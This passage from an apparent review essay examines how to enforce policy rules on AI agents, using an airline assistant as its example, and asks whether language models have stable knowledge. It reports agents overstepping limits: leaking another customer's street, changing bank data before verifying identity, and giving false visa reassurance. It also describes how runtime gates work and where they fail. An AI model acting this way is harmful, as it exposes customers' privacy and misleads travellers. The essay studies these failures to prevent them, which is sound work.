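Showing both records protects the account but compromises the other customer's privacy. Masking the house number helped, but agents then read out the candidates for the user to choose from, and named the other customer's street in nearly two thirds of the conversations where this could be checked. The street check avoids both harms by design if the customer is truthful, so the finding is that it barely reduced the number of completed tasks. It would not stop an impostor who knows the address.

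Such a lookup is an extreme case, but tools often don't show how much they have left out. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 lookup tools. Among the tools that cap their results in general-purpose servers and toolkits, 85 (about two in five) gave no sign that more records might exist. In 73 of those 85 cases, the underlying service provided a sign and the tool discarded it.

### Checking the log before a tool call

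If a rule refers only to the log, software can check it before an action takes effect. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of making such a check in simulated banking conversations. The rule required an agent to verify a customer's identity before changing any data.

Their first design divided each conversation into phases, such as verification and execution, and allowed the agent different tools in each. Code determined the current phase, and when it was wrong, changes could get past the gate. With the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the agent broke the rule in 4.4% of tasks, compared with 4.3% without the gate, and its success rate fell from 46% to 20%.

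The other design was a gate with a single check. If the log contained no successful verification, the software intercepted any attempt to change data and asked the agent to verify first. None of 467 such calls went through before verification, and the agent completed 49% of its tasks. The cost per task rose from about 0.9 to 2.2 cents. The design guarantees that no call goes through before verification, so the experiment's new finding is that the gate did not hinder the agent's work. It was an easy test, though, because DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the only model for which Lim and colleagues report the gate, seldom broke the rule unaided. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it in 42% of tasks under the same conditions.

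*SOTERIA* (He, Desai et al., 2026) enforces rules much closer to the airline's. One rule allows a cancellation only after an earlier call has checked the same reservation and confirmed that the passenger had not yet flown any of it. Another requires the amount of a refund to come from data returned by a reservation lookup, so that the agent cannot make it up. The system checks a plan against the rules before the agent starts, then checks each tool call against the log. On 207 tasks with four models, no run broke a rule, whereas the best rival system complied at most 93% of the time. Average task success was 1.7 times that of the best rivals, which He and colleagues attribute to the plan, since it gives a blocked agent another way forward.

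For programming, nobody can write one list of conditions in advance, because what an agent should inspect depends on the fault it has to repair. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, have a language model draft the conditions for each task. A typical condition requires the agent to inspect the code that calls a function before editing that function. Each condition specifies a type of action, a piece of the program and a pattern of events that must appear in the log. Ordinary code then checks the log, blocks any edit or submission whose conditions are unmet and reports what is missing to the agent.

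On a benchmark of 500 real software faults, this raised the share repaired from 56.2% to 68.0% with GPT-5-mini and from 75.8% to 80.6% with MiniMax-M2.5, while using fewer tokens. In a smaller test on 100 faults, the agent repaired 68 with the full system and 58 when the system could not hold back actions. But after the gate has held back the same action three times, it lets the action through and records which conditions were unmet.

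These conditions also establish less than the airline's. A logged result showing that no flight has been flown confirms the claim that a cancellation depends on, whereas a log entry showing that the agent opened a file establishes only that it had the chance to learn something. Xu and colleagues accept that the agent may misread what it finds. "Has looked at the callers" is therefore a much weaker condition than "knows that the edit is safe", though the improvement in repairs suggests that making agents look is still worthwhile.

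### Evidence that goes out of date

A complete search at 10:00 that returns one reservation establishes that there was only one at that time. If Sophia Silva can make another booking a minute later, that count may be wrong by the time the assistant cancels. Wetzk (2026) argues more generally in *Epi-Logic* that what matters is whether something relevant has changed in the interval, not how long the interval was.

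In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how well different safeguards draw this distinction. They took 16 database operations, such as releasing a dataset that had passed validation, and had another program change the data just before each operation took effect. Some changes made the operation unsafe, such as marking the validation as failed, while others were harmless, such as updating an audit field.

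When the software checked the conditions before writing, and the change was forced to happen between the two steps, 45.5% of trials ended in an unsafe write, the same share as with no check. In a separate test where changes arrived at random, the same safeguard allowed unsafe writes at most 0.2% of the time, because so little time passed between the check and the write. Agents that paused for 0.3 seconds and then wrote without a fresh check made unsafe writes in up to 66% of attempts when many programs were changing the data. Checking just before writing is therefore much better than relying on a search from earlier in the conversation, though the data can still change in the short time before the write.

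Databases can guard against writes based on outdated records by using version numbers, which increase whenever a record changes. A write goes ahead only if the number hasn't changed since the agent read the record. This prevented every unsafe write under the listed conditions, but it also blocked 80% of the operations in which the change was harmless. It worked only when the surrounding software stored the number. When the models had to supply it themselves, some gave the wrong number, and 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it was shown in 44% of its proposals. These results support keeping the record of what an agent has read outside the agent.

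The most precise safeguard included the conditions in the write, so the database checked them as it made the change. It allowed no unsafe writes under the listed conditions and blocked no harmless cases. For the airline, the command would be "cancel this reservation if it is the only one that fits". The tool would then enforce the plain version of Rule 1 by itself.

Checking that a reservation is the only match takes care, because the result depends on other records. In a similar case, Zheng and colleagues tried to delete an item only if no other record referred to it. The check missed every reference that another program was adding at the time. To catch these references, both programs had to lock the item before accessing it.

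### Conditions that nobody listed

Zheng and colleagues also created five hazards that their conditions did not mention, such as an approval that expired after the agent had read it. The precise safeguard stopped none of the five. The version check, which is cruder, stopped three because it reacts to any change in the record.

Every rule about evidence depends on someone having listed what the evidence must show. For a request to cancel a flight, that includes showing that the person asking is entitled to cancel it. In the work of He and colleagues, a language model drafts the rules, and the researchers then go through the policy by hand, clause by clause. Xu and colleagues have the model that drives the agent draft the rules too, and concede that it may miss the same things in both roles. Zhao and colleagues take the list of claims as given in their standard, and tested only whether one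 record fits and whether a record is empty.

When a permission's list of conditions is incomplete, the agent has more freedom than it should, but each listed condition still restricts it. The problem is more serious for duties.

### Can the assistant look up what Rule 2 needs?

If E φ means "the log settles φ", Rule 2 would become □(E visa → warn). If ChatGPT told Mark Pollard that he needed no visa without looking anything up, nothing in the log settled the question, so ChatGPT complied with the rule. A model would also comply when it gave any other false reassurance from its parameters, even if the parameters held the right answer, so the rule would no longer cover the fact it was written for.

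The natural reply is to make the assistant look such facts up. The airline could replace Rule 2 with two rules:

- **Lookup rule:** book a flight, or answer a question about entry requirements, only if the log contains a lookup for the traveller's nationality and destination.
- **Warning rule:** if the lookup returned a visa requirement, warn the traveller.

Like the hospital with the heart patient, the airline could then no longer plead ignorance. Software could even print the warning itself.

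Looking things up can also fail. Lim and colleagues compared agents that were given the necessary bank documents with agents that had to search for them. All five models succeeded much less often when they had to search. DeepSeek-v4-Pro's success rate, for example, fell from 46% to 21%. Those tasks needed nearly 19 documents on average, and only one search method was tested, so a single query to a table of visa rules should succeed far more often. But an assistant that searches badly can still satisfy a rule that only requires a search.

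The lookup rule is also harder to enforce than a rule about cancellations. A gate can intercept a booking because it is a tool call with a fixed format. ChatGPT's mistake was a sentence in a conversation, so to block it the software would need a classifier to detect that the sentence answers a question about visas, and the classifier would also make errors.

Most importantly, the airline can require lookups only for facts it has thought of. It can list visas, passport validity and vaccinations, but not everything in a model's parameters that a traveller might want to know, such as that the festival they are flying to see takes place in a different month. A rule that the assistant must mention any serious problem it knows of would cover such cases, and no set of lookups can replace it. But that rule refers to what the model knows, so an airline can use it only if there is a fact about what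 the model knows.

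## Is there a stable fact about what a language model knows?

Any method that infers a model's knowledge from its answers or activations needs to give the same result when the prompt changes slightly. If the assistant knows that Chile requires a visa, it should still count as knowing this when the traveller rewords the question, writes in Spanish or asks it to talk like a pirate. A sceptic would say that the model has no view about Chile, only tendencies to continue different texts in different ways. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) take an intermediate position, treating a model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability.

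K largely avoids the problem, because adding text to the context cannot remove information that the parameters carry. But it is hard to choose the runs for K, which is why people turned to queries and probes.

### Five definitions and one visa

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. Suppose that in March 2025 an assistant says that Australians need a visa for Chile. It explains the rule correctly and adds that check-in staff will ask for the visa. But it also says that Australians can enter every country in South America with only a passport.

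| Definition | What it requires | Does the assistant know? |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | The fact is true. The model is confident of it and of everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | No, because of the passport answer |
| Justified true belief | The fact is true, the model is confident of it, and sound reasoning or a training text supports it | Yes, if the explanation counts as support |
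| Knowledge as basic | The fact is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Yes, if the bank is whatever the model asserts; otherwise nobody can say |
| Intellectual virtue | The fact is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | Nobody can say without knowing what caused the answer |
| Predictive use | The model is probably right about the fact and its relevant consequences | Yes, if only check-in and documents are relevant |

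Fierro and colleagues found a real case of this kind. Llama-3-8B's outputs stated that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The model therefore did not meet the true-belief definition, though it met the ones based on justification and prediction.

Taken literally, the true-belief definition requires logical omniscience, so no person would meet it either. Fierro and colleagues suggest testing a large sample of consequences, but then the result may depend on which consequences are tested.

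They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. Asked whether models could know things in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes. The virtue definition won agreement from 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists, which is awkward because it is among the hardest to test. A rule worded only as "if you know" would let an airline's engineers and its auditor apply different definitions.

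### Rewording the question

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) distinguishes storing a fact from knowing it. Let g(q) be the share of a model's gradable answers to a question q that are right.

- The model encodes a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one task q that recreates the text around the fact.
- The model knows a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for every question q in a fixed set about it.

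The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with four questions per fact. Two were wordings of a direct question, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two were wordings of the reverse question, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to know 26% to 34% of them when they answered without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% even with reasoning. So for about a quarter of these facts, whether the model counts as having the fact depends on whether it must produce it in just one good context or in every context.

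Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical tests. The results in *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) seem to contradict this. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues switched sampling off and gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question. GPT-4.1, now several generations old, got 38.3% of one set of factual questions right in the original wording and 38.4% by majority vote across the wordings. Yet for 30% of the questions, its result changed between right, wrong and no attempt depending on the wording.

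The two findings are compatible. Calderon and colleagues compared distributions of scores, which can stay the same while the scores for some facts rise and others fall. Rule 2 concerns an individual fact, so the second finding matters more to the airline. Some of the variation may come from imperfect paraphrases, since human checkers agreed that only 92% to 98% of the pairs they saw asked exactly the same thing. Larger Qwen 3 models were more consistent, and reasoning also helped, but neither size nor reasoning removed the variation.

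Researchers disagree about what a changed answer means. *Hallucination-R1* and similar work treat it as a sign that the model may have the fact but cannot produce it reliably. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes another possibility, that the model's parameters are inconsistent and different wordings of a question bring out different parts of them.

Faghih and colleagues take the first view and count a right answer to any wording as evidence of latent knowledge. But every extra wording also gives the model another chance to guess. When they had models write their own paraphrases before answering, GPT-4.1's right answers rose from 39% to 42%, with almost no change in wrong ones. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9% to 12%, but its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68%, which looks more like increased guessing than recovered knowledge.

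Wu and colleagues put a neutral sentence before an unchanged question and measured how much the distribution of answers shifted, with a smaller shift meaning higher stability. Before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, for example, they added that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. On short factual questions, averaged over 16 models, a question the model got right had a higher stability score about 82% of the time than one it got wrong. On school statistics problems the figure was only 60%, where chance is 50%. Stability is therefore some evidence that an answer is right, as is agreement between repeated samples.

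### Other languages and simple consequences

A language model may answer the same question differently in Spanish and in English. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) put the same trivia questions to 30 models in six languages. Llama-3.1-8B and Granite-8B were about seven percentage points less accurate outside English, and several models with more than 20 billion parameters still varied noticeably across languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled open-ended answers from four models, including Llama 4 Maverick, and also found them systematically unstable across languages.

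Such comparisons are easy to misread because a model that makes the same errors in every language is perfectly consistent. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) therefore starts from the claims a model judges correctly in English and measures how many it still judges correctly in the other language. A perfectly accurate model is also consistent, so a rise in consistency may only reflect a rise in accuracy, as *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out.

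Some differences between languages are also legitimate. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) gives the example of whether to tip in a restaurant, where the usual answer is yes in English and no in Japanese. The answer to "Do I need a visa for Chile?" can also vary, because the language of the question is a clue to the traveller's nationality. A fair test would have to state the nationality.

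Developers can train models to be more consistent, but the improvement may be shallow. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. The gains from the method that improved consistency most did not carry over to free-text answers, so the method had probably not given the model one shared record of each fact.

Models also fail to recall facts when they have to draw simple consequences from them. Researchers described a "reversal curse" in older models, which could not answer questions that started from B after being trained on "A is B". Calderon and colleagues still found a gap in GPT-5, which recalled 83% of the facts it encoded when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. But the reverse questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, which suggests that the model had the link in both directions and had trouble producing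 it.

Pure logic is a harder test. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) used 350 families of reformulated problems. GPT-5.4 was consistent on 87% of the families overall but on only 50% of those with nested negations. An assistant might therefore agree that Australians need a visa but misjudge the equivalent statement "it is false that Australians don't need a visa". That mistake alone would be weak evidence that it knows nothing about visas.

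### When a document contradicts the model

Early experiments gave conflicting results. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues found that models ignored a contradicting passage about 47% of the time, but Xie and colleagues later found that models followed such a passage about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to how well the passages were written and argues that such experiments often test different situations.

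For each of 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, he showed five models a sentence that gave a false answer. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model adopted the false answer. The last column covers a subset of 100 questions, for which he added a warning that the document might contain errors.

| Model | Sentence shown with the question | Sentence shown after the model had answered | Model told to use its own knowledge |
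|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 85 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 84 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 96 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 73 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96 | 53 | 71 |

The models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so in many cases there was no knowledge to override. But knowing the right answer offered little protection. In a variant that reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer in the same message, the model adopted the false answer 98% of the time, even when its earlier answer had been right.

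The last column is the best evidence here that something stable underlies the answers. A single instruction made Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini mostly stop following the false sentence, even though it was still present. Their earlier answers therefore reflected deference to the document rather than loss of the fact. Deference is sometimes sensible, since a document about visas may be newer than the model.

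A model is less likely to defer to a false sentence when the fact it contradicts is well known. When the false sentence came after GPT-5.5's own answer, the model deferred to it on 95% of questions in the most obscure third and 71% in the best-known third. Jeripity Venkata cautions that results from short artificial documents may not carry over to real documents or to other kinds of fact.

### Playing a role

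If a role changed what a model knows, a traveller could remove the assistant's duty to warn by asking it to play someone who has never heard of visas. Sturgeon, Africa and Black's experiments with historical characters suggest that roles do not usually change what a model knows. The experiments compared five interventions: a prompt describing the character, up to 32 example answers in the context, training on 300 answers in character, a more intensive form of character training, and training on bad medical advice.

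The prompt alone made Llama 3.3 70B identify itself as the character every time, but prompts, examples and the shorter character training barely changed the probe's scores. The bad medical advice, which involved no character, changed them more than the intensive character training did. It raised the scores of false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28 on the scale from false to true, and the model then reasoned from false statements 82% of the time, compared with 35% after the shorter character training.

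Even a shallow role had some effect on what the model defended. It defended 14% of the falsehoods in character after the shorter training, but only 0.5% of similar falsehoods that its character would have rejected.

Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for these measurements and warn that the probes may detect how coherent or likely a statement is. The probes were trained on bare statements. When applied to conversations, they worked in Llama's deeper layers but did no better than chance in some middle ones. A statement's probe score only weakly predicted whether the model would defend it (correlation 0.21).

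Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, got a much less reassuring result. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate right from wrong answers, and included prompts that told the model to give the opposite answer to every question, so that the probe wouldn't just follow the model's behaviour. They then replayed a conversation in which an AI talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe still sorted general science questions correctly, but on questions about chakras it now scored wrong answers as factual. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores shifted back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories changed the scores much less.

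Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and did not establish that the model uses these representations. They think the model was playing a role and had not changed its beliefs. If so, the probe's output reflected the role, and if the beliefs did change, they were not stable. Neither interpretation helps an airline that wants to define knowledge by a probe. Checking the probe on general facts would not reveal the problem, because its results for those facts did not change. After a long conversation in which a traveller insists that Chile has dropped its visa requirement, the probe might still be right about Santiago but wrong about the visa.

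### Do coherence norms apply to language models?

If a person says both that Australians need a visa and that they don't, we say the person has made a mistake and should give up one of the claims. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask in *Are Language Models Rational?* whether a language model has any such obligation. If it doesn't, its contradictory answers aren't a sign of a defective belief, and it may have had no belief to begin with.

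Their argument depends on what a state is for. A false belief is defective, but imagining something false is not, because only beliefs are supposed to be true. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are for getting the next word right, and the text it learns from is full of contradictions, so requiring the model to be coherent would conflict with its task. People differ because the world they learn about contains no contradictions.

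But most models that people use have had further training, part of which rewards truthful answers. Hofweber and colleagues argue that this training can give the models' internal states a new function, which is to be true, and that coherence norms then apply. To extend this to degrees of belief, they define a model's credence in p as the probability that it assents when asked whether p, divided by the probability that it either assents or dissents.

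Suppose this gives 0.7 for "Australians need a visa" and 0.6 for "Australians don't need a visa", which add up to 1.3. The Brier score, a standard measure of inaccuracy, adds up the squared differences between the credences and the truth values, which are 1 for true and 0 for false. If a visa is required, the model scores 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45, and if not, 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would score 0.405 and 0.605, so they are more accurate whatever Chile's policy is. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that are more accurate whatever the truth is, so a system that aims at truth has a reason to be coherent.

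The weak point is whether the training aims at truth. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters reward what the raters believe to be true, and that their own definition of credence fails for a model that can lie. A tuned model is also still partly a product of the incoherent texts it was trained on, so when it contradicts itself, nobody can tell whether it has failed to keep its beliefs consistent or has correctly predicted inconsistent text. To separate these possibilities, Hofweber and colleagues propose training models from scratch on text whose consistency the experimenter controls.

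A model's grasp of the norms doesn't settle the matter either. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". The models mostly recognised them as odd, and accepted such sentences far more often when the speaker was only reading aloud. But their judgements about who could say such a sentence did not match their choices of what a speaker in that position would say. The models seemed to be recalling a rule about a famous paradox, which they could do even if the norm had no influence on what they themselves assert.

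### People are inconsistent too

A defender of stable knowledge can point out that people forget names they know, contradict themselves and change their answers when a question is reworded. Calderon and colleagues found that extra reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the reasoning models had encoded but could not produce directly, and they compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

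This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfect consistency, but a weaker argument that models know things, because with people we have other grounds for saying that the knowledge was there all along. Someone who finally remembers a name usually recognises it and can use it the next day, and someone who notices a contradiction can drop one of the claims for good. A model with fixed parameters may give the right answer after being corrected in one conversation and repeat the error in the next.

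The failures also differ in practice, because a forgetful travel agent lets down one customer at a time, while an assistant that fails on a certain phrase fails every traveller who uses it.

### Knowledge relative to a range of contexts

The airline could instead give up the idea that the assistant simply knows or doesn't know, and ascribe knowledge relative to a stated range. Let C be a set of contexts, and let p(c) be the probability that the model gives the right answer about φ in context c. Then:

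The model knows φ relative to C if φ is true and p(c) ≥ τ for at least a share θ of the contexts c in C.

The airline might set τ = 0.9 and θ = 0.95, and let C be the conversations in English or Spanish in which the traveller has given a nationality and a destination and no document contradicts the rule. Calderon and colleagues' two definitions are close to the extremes, since encoding requires only one context and knowledge requires all of them.

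Given C, τ and θ, any one version of a model either knows something or does not, even if its answers vary outside C. Testers can find out which by sampling contexts from C. The definition also makes it possible to break Rule 2. If ChatGPT gave the right answer in 96% of such conversations and Mark Pollard's was among the other 4%, it knew about the visa relative to C and failed to warn him.

However, someone has to choose the range of contexts, C, and the choice can be self-serving. A developer could add strange contexts to C until the model no longer counted as knowing anything, and so avoid every duty that depends on what the model knows. Drawing C from real conversations before testing the model would limit this. But real conversations change, and a result for one range may not hold for another.

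An experiment could show whether models have stable knowledge in a stronger sense than this. Researchers would take several thousand facts and vary the wording, language, role and accompanying documents together, which none of the experiments above did. For each fact, they would fit a single number to the answers in some kinds of context and use it to predict the answers in other kinds, allowing for general effects such as a model's weaker Spanish. They would then alter whatever internal structure seemed to carry the fact and check whether the answers changed together across contexts.

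If one number predicted all the held-back answers and one alteration changed them all, it would be hard to deny that the model has a single state that counts as knowledge. If each language or role needed its own number, the model would have knowledge only relative to a range. The results so far suggest that well-known facts will probably pass this test and obscure ones will fail it. Visa rules for less-travelled routes could easily fail.

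## How accurately do questions and probes report what a model knows?

Even if there is a stable fact about whether the assistant knows that Chile requires a visa, the airline's method of finding out may get it wrong. The rate of false "Yes" answers shows how far the method is from being sound, and the rate at which it misses things the assistant knows shows how far it is from being complete. (Strictly, a "No" about a known fact is unsound and only a "?" is incomplete, but under Rule 2 the traveller loses the warning either way.)

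To measure these rates, researchers have to establish what a model knows without relying on the method they are testing. Nobody can observe K, and a model that learned about visas from fallible web pages knows almost nothing about them in that strict sense, so every study uses a stand-in. The most common is an answer key, with a right answer counting as knowledge and a wrong one as ignorance. This method counts lucky guesses as knowledge. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a valid answer may also fail to match because the key leaves it out.

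### Do models decline when they should?

The simplest procedure is to ask the assistant questions and let it decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a set of difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. Because an answer key stands in for what the model knows, the results are mainly evidence about soundness.

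Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right and a net score of 67, which implies that it got about 12% wrong and declined, or only partly answered, the other 9%. About 87% of its definite answers were right, but when it did not get a question right, it gave a wrong answer more often than it declined. Models have still improved a great deal since Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, when the best models scored only slightly above 0, and the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

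The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right. It is about 57% for Fable 5.2 but only 4.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes Carbon's rate as the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. If Carbon answered only 45% correctly, it got about 2% of all the questions wrong, so at least 95% of its definite answers were right. An airline would prefer Carbon's behavior for a permission, where a false "Yes" does the damage, and might prefer Fable's for a duty.

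A low hallucination rate alone is not evidence of knowledge. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%, because it declined nearly every question it could not answer. The algorithm that always returns "?" is sound for a similar reason. Conversely, *Behold Mythos!* reported that the earlier Claude Fable 5 ranked first for right answers but 15th for avoiding wrong ones.

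Fable's wrong answers are not necessarily all failures of self-knowledge. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The net score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. If a calibrated model answers a question with a chance p of being right, it therefore gains p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which is positive whenever p is above one half. To get the best net score, it should answer whenever it thinks it is more likely to be right than wrong. An airline that wants 95% of definite answers to be right needs a model that declines far more often. The net score doesn't show whether a model misjudges its chances or judges them well and answers anyway.

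Developers can shift this threshold without changing what a model knows. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 when it had to answer questions from memory, and gave more right answers as well as more wrong ones. It also more often followed operators' instructions to assert low-harm claims it knew were false. If the airline's instructions discourage talk of visas, an auditor who asks about them may learn more about the instructions than about the model's knowledge.

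### What an ordinary question misses

Checking answers against a key is of little use for measuring completeness, because it counts every wrong answer as ignorance, even when the model knows the fact. A better stand-in for knowledge is encoding. Calderon and colleagues say that a model encodes a fact if it can supply the fact when shown the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. They chose facts that would be hard to guess from the text, and switched reasoning off for this test so that the model couldn't work out the answer.

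GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts when asked directly, and reasoning added about 12 points. A direct question with time to reason therefore missed only about 5% of the encoded facts. Rare facts were harder to recall. With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro could recall, in answer to all four questions, about 96% of the facts it had encoded for the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages, but 83% for the least visited fifth. Yet it had encoded nearly as many of the rare facts as of the popular ones (94.5% against 99.5%).

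The best evidence that completing a Wikipedia passage shows that a model has a fact comes from models trained to reason. In these models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that this test counted as encoded, but only 5% to 20% of the rest. If passing the test were luck, reasoning should have helped about equally in both groups. The test may also have missed some encoded facts.

### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

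A model might also have facts that no output reveals. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set out to measure this. They took a question with a list of right and wrong candidate answers and a scoring method, which is any rule that uses the model to give each candidate a number. The model's knowledge relative to a method S is

R(S) = the share of pairs (right answer, wrong answer) in which S gives the right answer the higher number.

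The model knows the answer perfectly, relative to a method S, if R(S) = 1. External methods may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to pieces of text, while internal methods may also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method has a higher average R over those facts than every external method, by more than chance would explain.

Gekhman and colleagues tried three external methods: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Their internal method was a linear probe. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are some of the scores from Gemma 2 9B:

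| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| R | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

On roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe beat every external method in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers sampled from the model were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong one for 9% of all questions. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter count, which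 also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%.

If the probe's ranking fairly reflects what the model knows, any procedure that relies on the model writing the answer can miss some of that knowledge, however often the auditor asks. But the ranking alone doesn't determine whether the model recognises an answer as correct. In the Volvo example, the probe scored even the best answer below 0.5, so an auditor using that threshold would conclude that the model recognised none of them. The airline needs a threshold that works across questions, and R doesn't measure whether one exists.

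Part of the result may also come from the probe's own training, since it learned from labelled questions of the same four types. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that can control for this, training one classifier on a model's own activations and another on representations from outside the model. Only the first classifier's advantage over the second counts as evidence of something that the model alone has.

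### A finding that its authors mostly reversed

A claim of hidden knowledge also depends on finding the best external method, and a good one is easy to overlook. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) at first reported a very large gap in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They averaged the difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers over 50 examples, then used the resulting direction to choose answers in multiple-choice tests. In five models with up to 8 billion parameters, this method beat the models' own output by up to 32 points on factual questions and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

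The paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, and its conclusion is largely the reverse of the original one. The new abstract covers 12 models and treats TruthfulQA as an exception. On the other tests, the direction does worse in every comparison than the best output obtained by having the model pick an option by its letter. The original comparison used the length-adjusted probability of each answer's text, which can give a right answer a low score just because its wording is unusual. On those tests, showing the model the options was enough to elicit most of the supposed hidden knowledge.

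Even in the original version, accuracy fell slightly, from 36.0% to 35.3%, when Armstrong and colleagues used the direction to choose among five answers that a model had written. Choosing perfectly among them would have given 46.7%.

The reversal does not refute Gekhman and colleagues, whose questions had no answer options and who already compared the probe with asking the model to verify each answer. But they did not try showing the model two candidates and asking which was right, which might narrow the gap. They also used only one wording per question and models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some apparently hidden knowledge would come out in the right context. Their models could pick answers out of a list that they had trouble producing themselves. Most plausibly, models recognise more than they can produce. This helps the airline, because "Does Chile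 require a visa?" already contains the answer that the model has to recognise.

Other attempts to get more information from activations have had modest results. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding activations to signals from the output raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions. AUROC is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On another task the gain was at most 0.004, but the output signals were already so good that they left little room for improvement.

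*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations predicted whether an answer was correct at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt did. The paper gives a good reason to expect such a small difference. The model's internal processing determines whether it refuses or makes something up, so something inside the model must correspond to that outcome, but whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and the model need not represent that at all.

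*Revealing economic facts* (2025) provides the clearest result on the other side. It found that a linear model trained on activations and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. This held for language models with up to 70 billion parameters, including a reasoning model. The method also worked without labelled examples of the statistic in question, so the labels can't fully explain the result. However, the linear model could be estimating a region's unemployment from what the activations reveal about its industries or wealth. That would be closer to implicit knowledge, which someone else can extract, than to a fact that the language model has but doesn't report.

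### Probes that read negations backwards

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested the soundness of probes on statements whose truth was not in doubt, and used a statement's truth as a stand-in for whether a model knew it. That is reasonable for "The city of Paris is in France", which all four of their models surely know, but it would be much less reasonable for an obscure visa rule.

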